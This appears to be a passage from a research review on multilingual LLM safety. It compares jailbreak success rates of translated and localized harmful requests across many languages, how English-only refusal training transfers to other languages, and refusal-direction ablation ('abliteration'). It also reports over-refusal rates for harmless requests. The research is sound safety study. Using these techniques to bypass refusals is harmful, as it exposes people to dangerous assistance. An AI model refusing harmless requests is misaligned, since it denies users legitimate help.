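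A newer 8-billion-parameter Apertus, version 1.5, has the same problem despite an even better average. Its rate on translated requests was 1.9% overall and 0.1% in both German and Chinese, but it was 9.0% in Zulu, 11.1% in Hausa and 15.5% in Yoruba. On localized requests in Hausa, it reached 38.6%. The model refused 36% of harmless requests in German and none in Hausa, so it seems much less likely to refuse any request in Hausa. But in Amharic, its rate on translated requests was only 3.7%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes earlier reviews for grouping African languages into one low-resource category, and differences like these support that criticism.

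Localizing the requests lowered the attack success rate for five of the seven models in the table and clearly raised it only for Apertus-8B. Adding local details without changing any other wording barely affected how often two of the models failed, but it changed which requests they failed on. A test with translated requests alone would therefore miss some failures.

A combined rate like the one from 2023 can be calculated here too. Each of the 200 requests had roughly 870 versions across all languages. At least one version got a harmful answer for 42.5% of the requests with Qwen3.5-27B, 74.5% with GPT-OSS-20B, and 100% with Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B. If Qwen's failures were spread evenly over requests, a rate of 0.4% would be enough to get harmful answers to about 97% of them. Its failures must therefore cluster on certain requests, which should make them easier to find and fix. But a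 very low average failure rate does not protect against someone who can try hundreds of versions.

The evidence is weakest for low-resource languages. Speakers checked samples of the requests in only 11 languages, none of them African, and a language model judged all the answers. Ratings from two other models matched its judgments only moderately, mostly because those models labeled fewer answers harmful. Their ratings still usually showed the same gap between English and other languages.

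### Commercial models that fail most in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) reused MultiJail to test 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at several levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each request.

A raw failure rate mixes up several causes, so they fitted a model of the kind that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. It puts the chance of a safe answer at

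σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]).

Here *θ* is the model's general safety, and *δ* adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of refusing has three parts: *β* for the request in English, *γ* for the language as a whole, and *τ* for any extra difficulty specific to that request in that language. The factor *α* sets how sharply a request separates safe models from unsafe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability by the same formula reward models use for differences in score. With *α* at 1, a model whose safety exceeds the difficulty by 2 gives a safe answer 88% of the time. If a translation adds 1 to the difficulty, the chance falls to 73%.

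Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. That count overstates how common the pattern is, because it includes all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones, which are the same few models at different settings. The 22 probably represent six or seven distinct models. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the older studies would predict.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in low-resource languages only because it did not understand the requests, but this explained only 2.2% of its answers. After correcting for it, Grok's failure rate was still 6 to 9 points higher in English than in the low-resource languages. They cannot explain the mechanism, but suggest that companies may aim for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

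Some requests were still harder for models to handle safely in low-resource languages. After adjusting for the overall effect of the language, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in each of the other seven languages. The gaps were largest for requests about physical matters such as theft and weapons. Models were also more likely in low-resource languages to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another.

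The dataset has flaws that affect both this study and the 2023 one. Native speakers rated 945 of its translations and found problems in 11% of them, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. A language model classified 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, and answering one of those may count as a failure even if it is the right response.

These results, like those for the 60 languages, cover single requests. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) write that single-request failures are largely fixed, but that attacks spread over several turns of a conversation still work. They also found no native-language examples about self-harm or sexual content in the safety datasets they examined for African languages. Refusals on those subjects in Hausa or Yoruba therefore depend almost entirely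 on transfer from other languages or on translated data.

Research has been slow to fill such gaps. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap in attention between English and other languages was widening. Even non-English languages with plenty of text received minimal attention. Developers could at least report a model's worst result across languages, since readers can learn very little about Apertus 1.5's behavior in Yoruba from its 1.9% average.

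### Training on many languages at once

*MPO* (2025) reports that models prefer safe answers to unsafe ones less strongly in lower-resource languages, and that failures are more common where this preference is weaker. The obvious remedy is to train refusals in more of these languages, which should strengthen the preference.

In 2023, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on safety examples in ten languages. They wrote 50 English examples, of which 30% were harmful requests with safe answers, and had the model translate them into the nine other languages. Training on all 500 examples cut the average rate of unsafe answers outside English from 10.2% to 4.0%. A larger share of safety examples made the model even safer but lowered its scores on general tests. Because they trained and tested in the same languages, the improvement is not evidence that safety training carries over from one language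 to another.

*How I Aligned Your Model* trained several models on refusals and helpful answers in English and 43 other languages, then applied DPO. It tested models in the same 43 languages and in 16 that were not used in training. The table shows attack success rates on translated requests for the three models with results from before and after training.

| Model | 43 training languages, before | 43 training languages, after | 16 other languages, before | 16 other languages, after |
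|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The models improved almost as much in languages they had not been trained on. Some of these are close relatives of training languages, such as Bosnian (Croatian and Serbian) and Galician (Portuguese and Spanish), so transfer to them is not surprising. Basque and Georgian are better tests because they have no relatives in the training set. Apertus-8B's rate fell from 13.7% in both languages to 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian. It fell less in Hausa, from 11.1% to 6.9%.

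For Olmo, part of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer. Its refusal rate for harmless requests outside English rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. The rate rose only slightly for Llama, from 4.5% to 5.3%, and fell for Apertus, from 10.3% to 6.3%. The training therefore seems to have taught those two models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. All three models scored worse on a grade-school math test, with Llama's score dropping from 84.0 to 68.5.

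These results show transfer from many languages to a few more. This is easier than transfer from English alone, because training on refusals in 44 languages rules out learning to refuse only in English.

### Two sizes of Apertus

Apertus allows a fairly direct comparison of sizes because its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions belong to the same release. The larger model failed more often on translated requests (13.0% against 10.1%), though the margins of error overlap slightly. It also failed more often in the second test (14.2% against 10.5%), where the margins do not overlap.

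The larger model was safer than the smaller one in English in both tests, so its extra failures are specific to other languages. For reworded requests in the first test, the gap between English and the translated average was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 7.7 points for the larger one. In the second test, it was 4.2 points and 9.9 points. If larger models carried their refusals over more fully, the gap should have been smaller for the larger model.

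The larger model failed on fewer localized requests than the smaller one in the first test (6.0% versus 12.2%), but not in the second (9.3% versus 8.7%).

The larger model also refused about half as many harmless requests (5.3% against 10.2%). It may have a higher threshold for refusing, which would make it more helpful but also cause some of its extra failures. That can't be the whole explanation, because a higher threshold should have increased its failures in English too.

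### Whether failures rise before they fall

One possible explanation for such results is that failures first rise with model size and then fall. A small model would be too poor at Zulu to give a harmful answer. A somewhat larger model could process the request well enough to comply, and would do so because its refusals had not carried over from English. An even larger model would refuse, because it could match the request to the kind it refuses in English.

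The attack success rate is *u*(1 − *r*), where *u* is the chance that a model understands a harmful request and can write a usable answer, and *r* is the chance that it refuses when it could do so. Suppose *u* and *r* are 10% and 20% for a small model, 60% and 30% for a medium one, and 95% and 95% for a large one. Their attack success rates are then 8%, 42% and about 5%. The medium model has the highest rate, even though both *u* and *r* increase with model size.

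GPT-4's results from 2023 roughly follow this pattern across languages instead of model sizes. The share of clear answers, a rough stand-in for *u*, was about a third in Hmong and Guarani, 70% in Zulu, 88% in Scots Gaelic and 94% in Bengali. The rate of harmful answers was 29% in Hmong, 16% in Guarani, 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 13% in Bengali. Failures were most common where GPT-4 was fairly capable in the language but had not learned to refuse in it reliably. Deng and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 2, which had the lowest unsafe rate of the open models they tested but gave many more invalid answers.

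The next table turns to size. It shows attack success rates on translated requests for three model families from *How I Aligned Your Model*.

| Language | Olmo, 7B → 32B | Llama, 8B → 70B | Apertus, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10.2% → 3.0% | 8.7% → 5.0% | 8.4% → 9.8% |
| Arabic | 34.6% → 13.9% | 10.3% → 3.4% | 9.6% → 9.1% |
| Korean | 38.6% → 15.4% | 30.7% → 11.0% | 17.3% → 16.0% |
| Hungarian | 27.3% → 21.9% | 13.0% → 1.2% | 10.4% → 24.0% |
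| Bengali | 27.5% → 25.1% | 30.8% → 14.0% | 9.2% → 18.2% |
| Albanian | 17.7% → 25.8% | 13.2% → 4.0% | 12.4% → 15.2% |
| Maltese | 10.4% → 17.0% | 8.4% → 2.9% | 10.3% → 14.1% |
| Hausa | 19.4% → 21.8% | 8.7% → 11.0% | 10.1% → 9.6% |

The Olmo results fit the idea well. Failures fell sharply in Chinese, Arabic and Korean, which have plenty of text, and rose in Albanian, Maltese and Hausa, which have much less. The Llama results are at least compatible with it. Failures fell in every language in the table except Hausa, as they would if the larger model were past the peak in the others. However, the two Olmo models come from different releases (3 and 3.1), as do the two Llama models (3.1 and 3.3), so newer safety training could have produced the same changes.

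Weak comprehension does not explain the Apertus results well, and Apertus is the only one of the three families with both sizes from a single release. If weak comprehension were holding down the smaller model's failure rate, one would expect the largest increases in Hausa and Zulu. Instead, the rate more than doubled in Hungarian, barely changed in Hausa, and fell from 7.7% to 7.1% in Zulu.

The treatment of garbled answers could also distort comparisons between these models. The figures for the smaller Olmo and Llama come from a later round of testing than the rest. Apertus-8B was tested in both rounds, and its results usually agreed to within about two points, but its rate in Amharic was 4.9% in the earlier round and 31.8% in the later one. The later round appears to have excluded garbled answers, which the earlier one counted as not harmful. If so, this scoring change raised the Amharic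 rate more than sixfold. It would not explain why the larger Olmo has a higher rate than the smaller one in Albanian and Maltese, though, because excluding garbled answers should raise the smaller model's rate and narrow the gap.

Olmo-3-7B's failure rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after the multilingual safety training, although Amharic was one of the training languages and the rate fell in almost every other language. Perhaps the model learned enough Amharic to comply before it learned to refuse, but a single outlier in a language with so many garbled answers is weak evidence for that.

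The rising half of the idea is therefore well supported as a statement about competence. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) likewise warns that safety tests in low-resource languages often fail to distinguish refusal from basic failures of grammar. The claim that failures peak at some model size is still unproven, because testing two sizes per family can show an increase or a decrease but not a peak, and an attack success rate alone can't separate *u* from *r*.

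The fall is not guaranteed either. It happens only if *r* improves outside English, and in Apertus it did not, even though the larger model is almost nine times the size of the smaller one. A proper test would use at least three sizes with identical safety training and count unusable answers separately. Training the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama on the same English refusals is a partial test, since it removes differences in the safety data.

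## English-only refusal training at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran that partial test and measured the results in 12 European languages. In the languages with less text, the larger model gave harmful answers nearly three times as often as the smaller one, the opposite of what we would expect if refusals carried over more fully in larger models. But the smaller model often answered in the wrong language, which probably explains much of the difference.

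### The same refusals for two models

Both models started out "abliterated", meaning that other developers had removed each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Abliterated models answer most harmful requests, so any refusals that appear after further training should come mainly from that training.

The training data, called RefusEU, consists of harmful requests that language models wrote directly in each language. The requests cover 14 categories of crime and use ten styles, such as youth slang or a claim to scientific authority. For DPO training, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the chosen answers and its abliterated version wrote the rejected ones. The researchers trained on four mixtures of this data. The test set has 1,400 other requests per language, 100 for each category.

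The table gives average attack success rates. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model | Training examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released by Meta | – | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
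| Refusals removed | – | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Trained on English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on the six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Trained on all 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Trained on all except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

In the lower-resource languages, Meta's released models failed 18.5% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 4.4% at 70 billion. After English-only refusal training, the larger model did worse, failing 9.1% of the time compared with 3.3% for the smaller one. Slovak and Slovenian account for about four fifths of that difference. In Slovenian the larger model failed 19.8% of the time and the smaller one 2.1%, while in Polish both failed about 2% of the time.

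The larger model's better command of these languages can't explain much of this. Without working refusals, a model's attack success rate mostly reflects how often it can write a usable harmful answer, and the two models' rates were fairly close (59.0% and 68.7%). English-only training eliminated 94% of the smaller model's harmful answers in these languages and 87% of the larger one's. The larger model therefore seems to refuse less reliably outside English after this training.

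English-only training carried over to other languages to a large extent, though Krasnodębska and colleagues rightly conclude that it does not ensure safety in them. Training on fewer than 3,000 English examples cut the larger model's rate of harmful answers in Polish from 88.9% to 2.1%, and the model still answered in Polish.

The larger model had its lowest failure rates after training on all 12 languages. The smaller model failed more often in the lower-resource languages after this training than after English-only training (6.0% against 3.3%), even though the 12-language mixture included refusals in those languages. The paper's text says the mixture gave the lowest failure rates at both sizes, but its figures contradict this for the smaller model.

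### Answers in the wrong language

After English-only training, the larger model answered at least 99% of requests in the language of the prompt. The smaller model used the prompt's language much less often, as the table shows. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the smaller model's decline in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian as nearly 40%, but their detailed figures show drops of 41 to 50 percentage points.

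| Language | 8B answers in the prompt's language, before → after | 8B harmful answers, % of all answers | 8B harmful answers, highest possible % of answers in the prompt's language | 70B harmful answers, % of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.9% → 99.9% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| German | 88.1% → 44.6% | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Polish | 91.1% → 75.9% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Czech | 82.1% → 40.8% | 2.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
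| Slovak | 73.8% → 23.4% | 3.6 | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| Slovenian | 87.1% → 43.7% | 2.1 | 4.8 | 19.8 |
| Lithuanian | 90.0% → 57.7% | 3.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Latvian | 82.4% → 53.2% | 6.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 |

English-only training could have produced this pattern as follows:

1. DPO on English refusals makes openings such as "I cannot" more probable.
2. A harmful request in Slovak produces some of the same internal activity as its English translation, so it also makes those openings more probable.
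3. Before training, the smaller model already left Slovak in about a quarter of its answers. A modest push toward an English opening is therefore often enough to make it switch.
4. After an English opening, the model usually continues in English. That is the language in which it learned to refuse, and there it gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time.
5. The larger model begins its answer in Slovak. To refuse, it needs Slovak words that the training never directly made more probable, and sometimes it complies instead.

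The fourth column shows how much this could matter if every harmful answer was in the prompt's language. On that assumption, the smaller model's average rate across the six lower-resource languages rises from 3.3% to 7.7%, close to the larger model's 9.1%. Switching languages could therefore explain most of the reversal, but not the large difference in Slovenian. The calculation is rough because the model may have switched to English mainly when it was refusing, in which case the answers that stayed in Slovak are not a random sample.

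Krasnodębska and colleagues report how many answers were in the prompt's language, but not which languages the others were in. English is the most likely language, given what other Llama models do.

### Training in one language at a time

The researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter model separately on each of the other 11 languages. The next table shows eight of the 12 single-language models. The last two columns average the results for the six lower-resource languages, excluding the training language in the Lithuanian and Latvian rows.

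| Training language | Harmful answers in English | Lower-resource answers in the prompt's language | Harmful answers in lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 49% | 3.3% |
| French | 1.1% | 16% | 3.5% |
| German | 3.9% | 13% | 7.7% |
| Spanish | 6.6% | 44% | 11.8% |
| Italian | 3.7% | 83% | 14.5% |
| Portuguese | 5.3% | 77% | 16.9% |
| Lithuanian | 26.6% | 7% | 15.6% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 28% | 23.4% |

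English and French were the best training languages, and Latvian and Lithuanian were the worst. Training in English worked better than training in the target language in 7 of 11 cases, including Latvian (6.2% against 8.1%).

These results mostly fit the switching explanation. The model trained in French seldom answered in the lower-resource languages, and it refused almost every harmful request in English. The models trained in Italian and Portuguese mostly kept to the prompt's language and failed much more often. The model trained in Lithuanian nearly always answered in a different language from the prompt but still failed often. If it was switching to English, those failures are not surprising, because more than a quarter of its answers to English requests were harmful.

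Copying English examples can't fully explain the switching, though, because after training on German refusals alone, the model answered German requests in German only 17% of the time. DPO may be partly responsible. A model can satisfy it by making both the preferred and rejected German answers less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further, and an English refusal could then take their place. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

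Uneven data quality doesn't explain why some languages were better for training. A researcher read 100 examples per language, machine-translated into English, and judged the rejected answer dangerous in 93 of the English examples, 63 of the Latvian, 63 of the French and 57 of the German. Examples in which both answers are safe teach a model little about harm. But French and German worked well for training while Latvian didn't, even though Latvian had at least as many examples with a dangerous rejected answer.

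Related languages had some advantage. The model trained in Slovak did best in Czech (a 4.6% failure rate), slightly better than in Slovak, and the one trained in Portuguese did best in Spanish (2.1%). But French training worked worst in Italian (13.4%), and Lithuanian training worked about as well in Italian and German as in Latvian, its closest relative. Spanish and Portuguese also had the lowest failure rates after English training, so they may simply be easy languages for this model.

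### Whether an English refusal counts as transfer

When a user asks in Slovak for help with a robbery, a refusal in English prevents misuse as well as a refusal in Slovak. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave nearly every request in the test the same one-sentence refusal in English. It answered under 1% of the German requests in German, and its attack success rate was below 2% in every language.

But an English refusal is evidence of transfer only if the model refused because the request was harmful. Every example in RefusEU ends in a refusal, so a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing everything. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Scores on their multiple-choice exams hardly changed, but those exams might not reveal over-refusal.

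The closest test they ran used 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. Another model scored how well each answer did the task, from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, English-only training lowered the smaller model's average from 2.05 to 1.14, almost the minimum, and the larger model's from 4.15 to 3.48. The published scores deserve limited weight because they contain some duplicated figures that look like copying errors. If they are roughly right, the smaller model had become nearly useless in these languages, which makes its low rate of harmful answers there less impressive.

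English refusals may also protect only when the model can choose which language to answer in. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that forcing a small model to answer in the prompt's language can make it less safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested a similar restriction on four commercial models that had read a web page supporting a harmful request. The request was in English, and the model had to answer either in English or in the page's language. Requiring the page's language raised the rate of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%, and the increase was mainly in Chinese and Hindi.

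An English refusal of a Slovak request therefore shows, at most, that the recognition of harm has carried over. The smaller model's results in Spanish and Portuguese are better evidence that refusing carries over too. The model answered at least 99% of requests in those languages in the language of the request, and English-only training cut its rate of harmful answers from over 70% to under 0.5%.

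### Other differences between the two models

The two models differ in more than size. The paper describes the smaller starting model as a version of Llama 3.1 8B, but links to NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated. Its developer, mlabonne, describes that model as a DPO fine-tune of an abliterated Daredevil-8B (*NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*). Daredevil-8B is a merge of nine models built on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, according to mlabonne (2024, *Daredevil-8B*).

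This matters because Llama 3 8B is much more prone to answering in English than Llama 3.1 8B, as *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* found. Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.8% of the RefusEU requests in the right language. The switching to English that seems to explain most of the reversal may therefore come from the model's version rather than its size. The comparison between released models and the comparison after English-only training also used different small models.

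The two models may also have received different amounts of training. The researchers used the same settings for both but twice as many processors for the larger one. If each processor handled its own examples, each update to the larger model covered twice as many examples, so it received about 180 updates from the English data and the smaller model about 360. Undertraining could explain some of the larger model's failures in Slovenian, although it had learned to refuse English requests almost perfectly. On the other hand, the rejected answers in the data came from the larger model before this training, so the data may have suited it better. Differences in training also obscured the effect of size in the toxicity experiments.

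Traces of Meta's original safety training may also have survived the removal of refusals, particularly in German, where the smaller abliterated model gave harmful answers only 26% of the time. If so, English training could have restored refusals that the models had once learned in other languages, which would explain some of the apparent transfer, perhaps at both sizes.

The measurements also have weaknesses. The requests are synthetic, and the two classifiers that judged the test answers had also filtered the training data. Some rates for the released models are different in an appendix, such as 13.2% instead of 2.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model in Polish, though the larger model still does better on the lower-resource languages. The paper reports only one result per setup, so it is unclear how much repeating the training would change the figure for Slovenian.

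Two sizes can't establish a trend, but the Apertus models also had a larger gap between English and other languages at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, so this result is less likely to be a fluke. Repeating the experiment with an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B and counting harmful answers for each language would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### Other experiments with the same safety data

Few other experiments vary model size while keeping the safety data the same. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean. Their method adds a small classifier that reads a middle layer, where the model groups requests by meaning more than by language. The classifier estimates whether a request is harmful, and the model learns to use that estimate when it answers. The average attack success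 rate over ten languages stayed around 3% to 4% at every size, but this average includes the three training languages and could hide changes in Swahili.

The classifier improved with the model's general ability. Yang and colleagues fitted its accuracy in Swahili with the formula *S* = *c*(1 − *a*e^(−*bM*)), where *M* is the model's score on a general knowledge exam in Swahili and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Accuracy rises with *M* and then levels off. The curve fits the Qwen2.5 models closely (*R*² = 0.988), but a close fit is easier to achieve with three adjustable constants and only a handful of model sizes.

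Ordinary DPO on the same data lowered Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate in Swahili from 46% to 19%, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's only from 56% to 47%, though the two models are similar in size. The rates appear to come from about 100 requests per language, so the smaller drop could be chance.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found a similar contrast after training only on high-resource languages. On one multilingual test, Gemma 2 9B failed 1.2% of the time and Qwen3 8B failed 5.9%. Such differences mostly disappear when the training covers many languages, as in *How I Aligned Your Model*, where four models of similar size had failure rates between 1.3% and 2.9%. Comparing two sizes from different model families would therefore reveal little about the effect of size, especially after training in only a few languages.

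Results for Swahili also depend heavily on how unusable answers are treated. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The model's failure rate in Swahili was 94.9% both before training and after DPO, so refusals seem not to have transferred to Swahili at all. In Italian, which was also absent from the training data, the rate fell from 14.0% to 8.9%.

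However, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that 87% of the same model's answers in Swahili were invalid before fine-tuning. The two results are compatible if Qin and colleagues counted invalid answers as failures, in which case most of the 94.9% reflects Qwen3's poor Swahili rather than answers that help with crimes. Refusal training in other languages reduced the invalid answers by about 10%, and unsafe answers rose by a matching amount. The same training made Llama 3 8B safer in Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data.

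## Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

When a model refuses a request in English but complies with its Swahili translation, it may not have recognized the Swahili request as harmful, or it may have recognized the harm and complied anyway. Recognition here means only that the model's internal activity reliably differs between harmful and harmless requests. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A model that doesn't recognize the harm probably needs to learn more Swahili, while one that recognizes it and still complies may need only a small correction.

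### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction like the one missing from the abliterated Llama models, researchers give a model a set *H* of harmful requests and a set *N* of harmless ones. They record the activity *h*(*x*) at one layer just after the model has read request *x*, and subtract one average from the other:

*r* = (average of *h*(*x*) over *H*) − (average of *h*(*x*) over *N*).

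Suppose *h*(*x*) had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. Then *r* would be (4, 0), because the two averages differ only in the first number. In a real model, *r* has thousands of numbers.

Weakening this direction makes the model answer requests it used to refuse, and strengthening it makes the model refuse more. Arditi and colleagues showed this for English in 2024. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed it in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction cut the refusal rate in English from 99% to 2% and barely changed the model's score on a knowledge exam. The paper also tested two other directions, calculated the same way from different places in the model. Removing one left the refusal rate at 100%, and removing the other left it at 55%.

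The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than refused requests with answered ones, so the resulting direction may reflect recognition of harm, refusal or both. Researchers disagree on what to call it, and some use the name "harmfulness direction".

### One direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages and gave three models 572 harmful requests in each language. The table shows compliance, the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse. The numbers in parentheses show how well harmful and harmless requests separate inside the model.

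| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% (0.50) | 3.5% (0.22) | 11.9% (0.23) | 10.0% (0.24) | 82.9% (0.32) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% (0.39) | 13.5% (0.24) | 14.9% (0.20) | 21.0% (0.21) | 74.0% (0.29) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% (0.31) | 1.4% (0.29) | 3.1% (0.28) | 4.5% (0.28) | 56.6% (0.23) |

Compliance is a little broader than attack success, because a model can comply without doing harm. In one test, Gemma accepted a Korean request for a campaign mocking overweight people but wrote one that encouraged them to feel good about their bodies.

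Removing the English refusal direction substantially raised compliance in all 14 languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, bringing compliance close to or above 90% in the other languages where the models normally refuse. Strengthening the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

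This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a resemblance between languages would be, because changing the direction changes what the model does. But it doesn't show that English training produced the refusals in German or Thai, since the developers may have trained the model on safety examples in those languages too.

If the direction is shared, the failures in Yoruba need another explanation. Wang and colleagues point to the separation scores. These are silhouette scores, calculated as (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, where *a* is a request's average distance from others of its own kind and *b* is its average distance from the other kind. A score of 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. English has the highest score in every model, so harmful requests are harder to tell from harmless ones in the other languages.

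But the silhouette scores don't explain the high compliance in Yoruba. In Llama, Yoruba scores higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. A silhouette score measures separation in any direction, including directions unrelated to refusal. The opening word that best distinguished Llama's refusals of Yoruba requests was the English "I", so those few refusals probably often began in English.

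Another of their findings supports their explanation better. A model's activity for harmful requests it answered tended to lie between its activity for harmless requests and its activity for harmful requests it refused. When the researchers shifted the activity for answered requests toward that for refused ones, compliance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% in six languages, which did not include Yoruba.

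### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 14B in three more. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Such high starting rates make it hard to see what a direction does. Removing a direction can't raise compliance by more than 8 points in Tajik, however well it works. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the largest increase possible:

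normalized effect = (after − before) / (1 − before).

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, which eliminated nearly all refusals (an effect of 0.75/0.76, or about 0.99). Removing Bashkir's own direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 0.88 to 0.72, so the model refused more often. The effect was −0.16/0.12, or −1.33 (−1.30 using unrounded rates).

The next table gives the normalized effects for all 16 combinations, based on her compliance rates.

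| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction works in all four languages, including those where the model seldom refuses. The Belarusian direction works well in English and Belarusian, but less well in the other two. The Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English.

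The Tajik direction eliminated 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English, so Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik. The large negative numbers also exaggerate the changes, since a 16-point drop counts as −1.33 when it starts from 0.88 but only −0.21 when it starts from 0.24.

The weak directions may partly result from measuring at the layer Ivanova used for English. Bashkir's direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at that layer, but the two were more similar at later layers. For Tajik, the best match came at earlier layers. These languages may therefore have a usable direction that a measurement at one fixed layer misses. The study also covers only one model, and Ivanova was least sure of the Bashkir translations.

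Strengthening the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse many requests in these languages with this intervention. This does not show that it recognizes the requests as harmful, because strengthening the direction can also make a model refuse harmless ones.

### A weak language with a strong direction

The Arabic result in one model seems to contradict the Bashkir result. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) permanently strengthened a "safety vector" in three models. They calculated this vector with the same formula as the refusal direction, once from English requests and once from Arabic ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

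| Model | Language of the requests | Unchanged | With English vector | With Arabic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 79.5% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arabic | 71.8% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 95.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Yi 6B | English | 81.3% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Yi 6B | Arabic | 34.6% | 77.8% | 50.9% |

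Yi refused only about a third of the Arabic requests, yet the Arabic vector raised its refusal rate in English to 100%. By Ivanova's account, a direction from a language with such weak refusals should not work so well. But refusing a third of requests may be enough to produce an effective direction. Qwen2.5 14B refused far fewer, 12% in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik. The tests also differ, because Ivanova's table shows the effect of removing a direction, while Abu Shairah and colleagues strengthened one in a model that already refused most English requests.

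In both studies, the English direction had a larger effect in the weaker language than that language's own direction. In Yi, the English direction raised Arabic refusals to 77.8%, while the Arabic direction raised them only to 50.9%. Such a language is therefore unlikely to be missing a separate refusal mechanism. However, Abu Shairah and colleagues did not report how often the changed models refused harmless requests in Arabic, so some of these gains may be over-refusal.

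### Harm that a model recognizes but does not refuse

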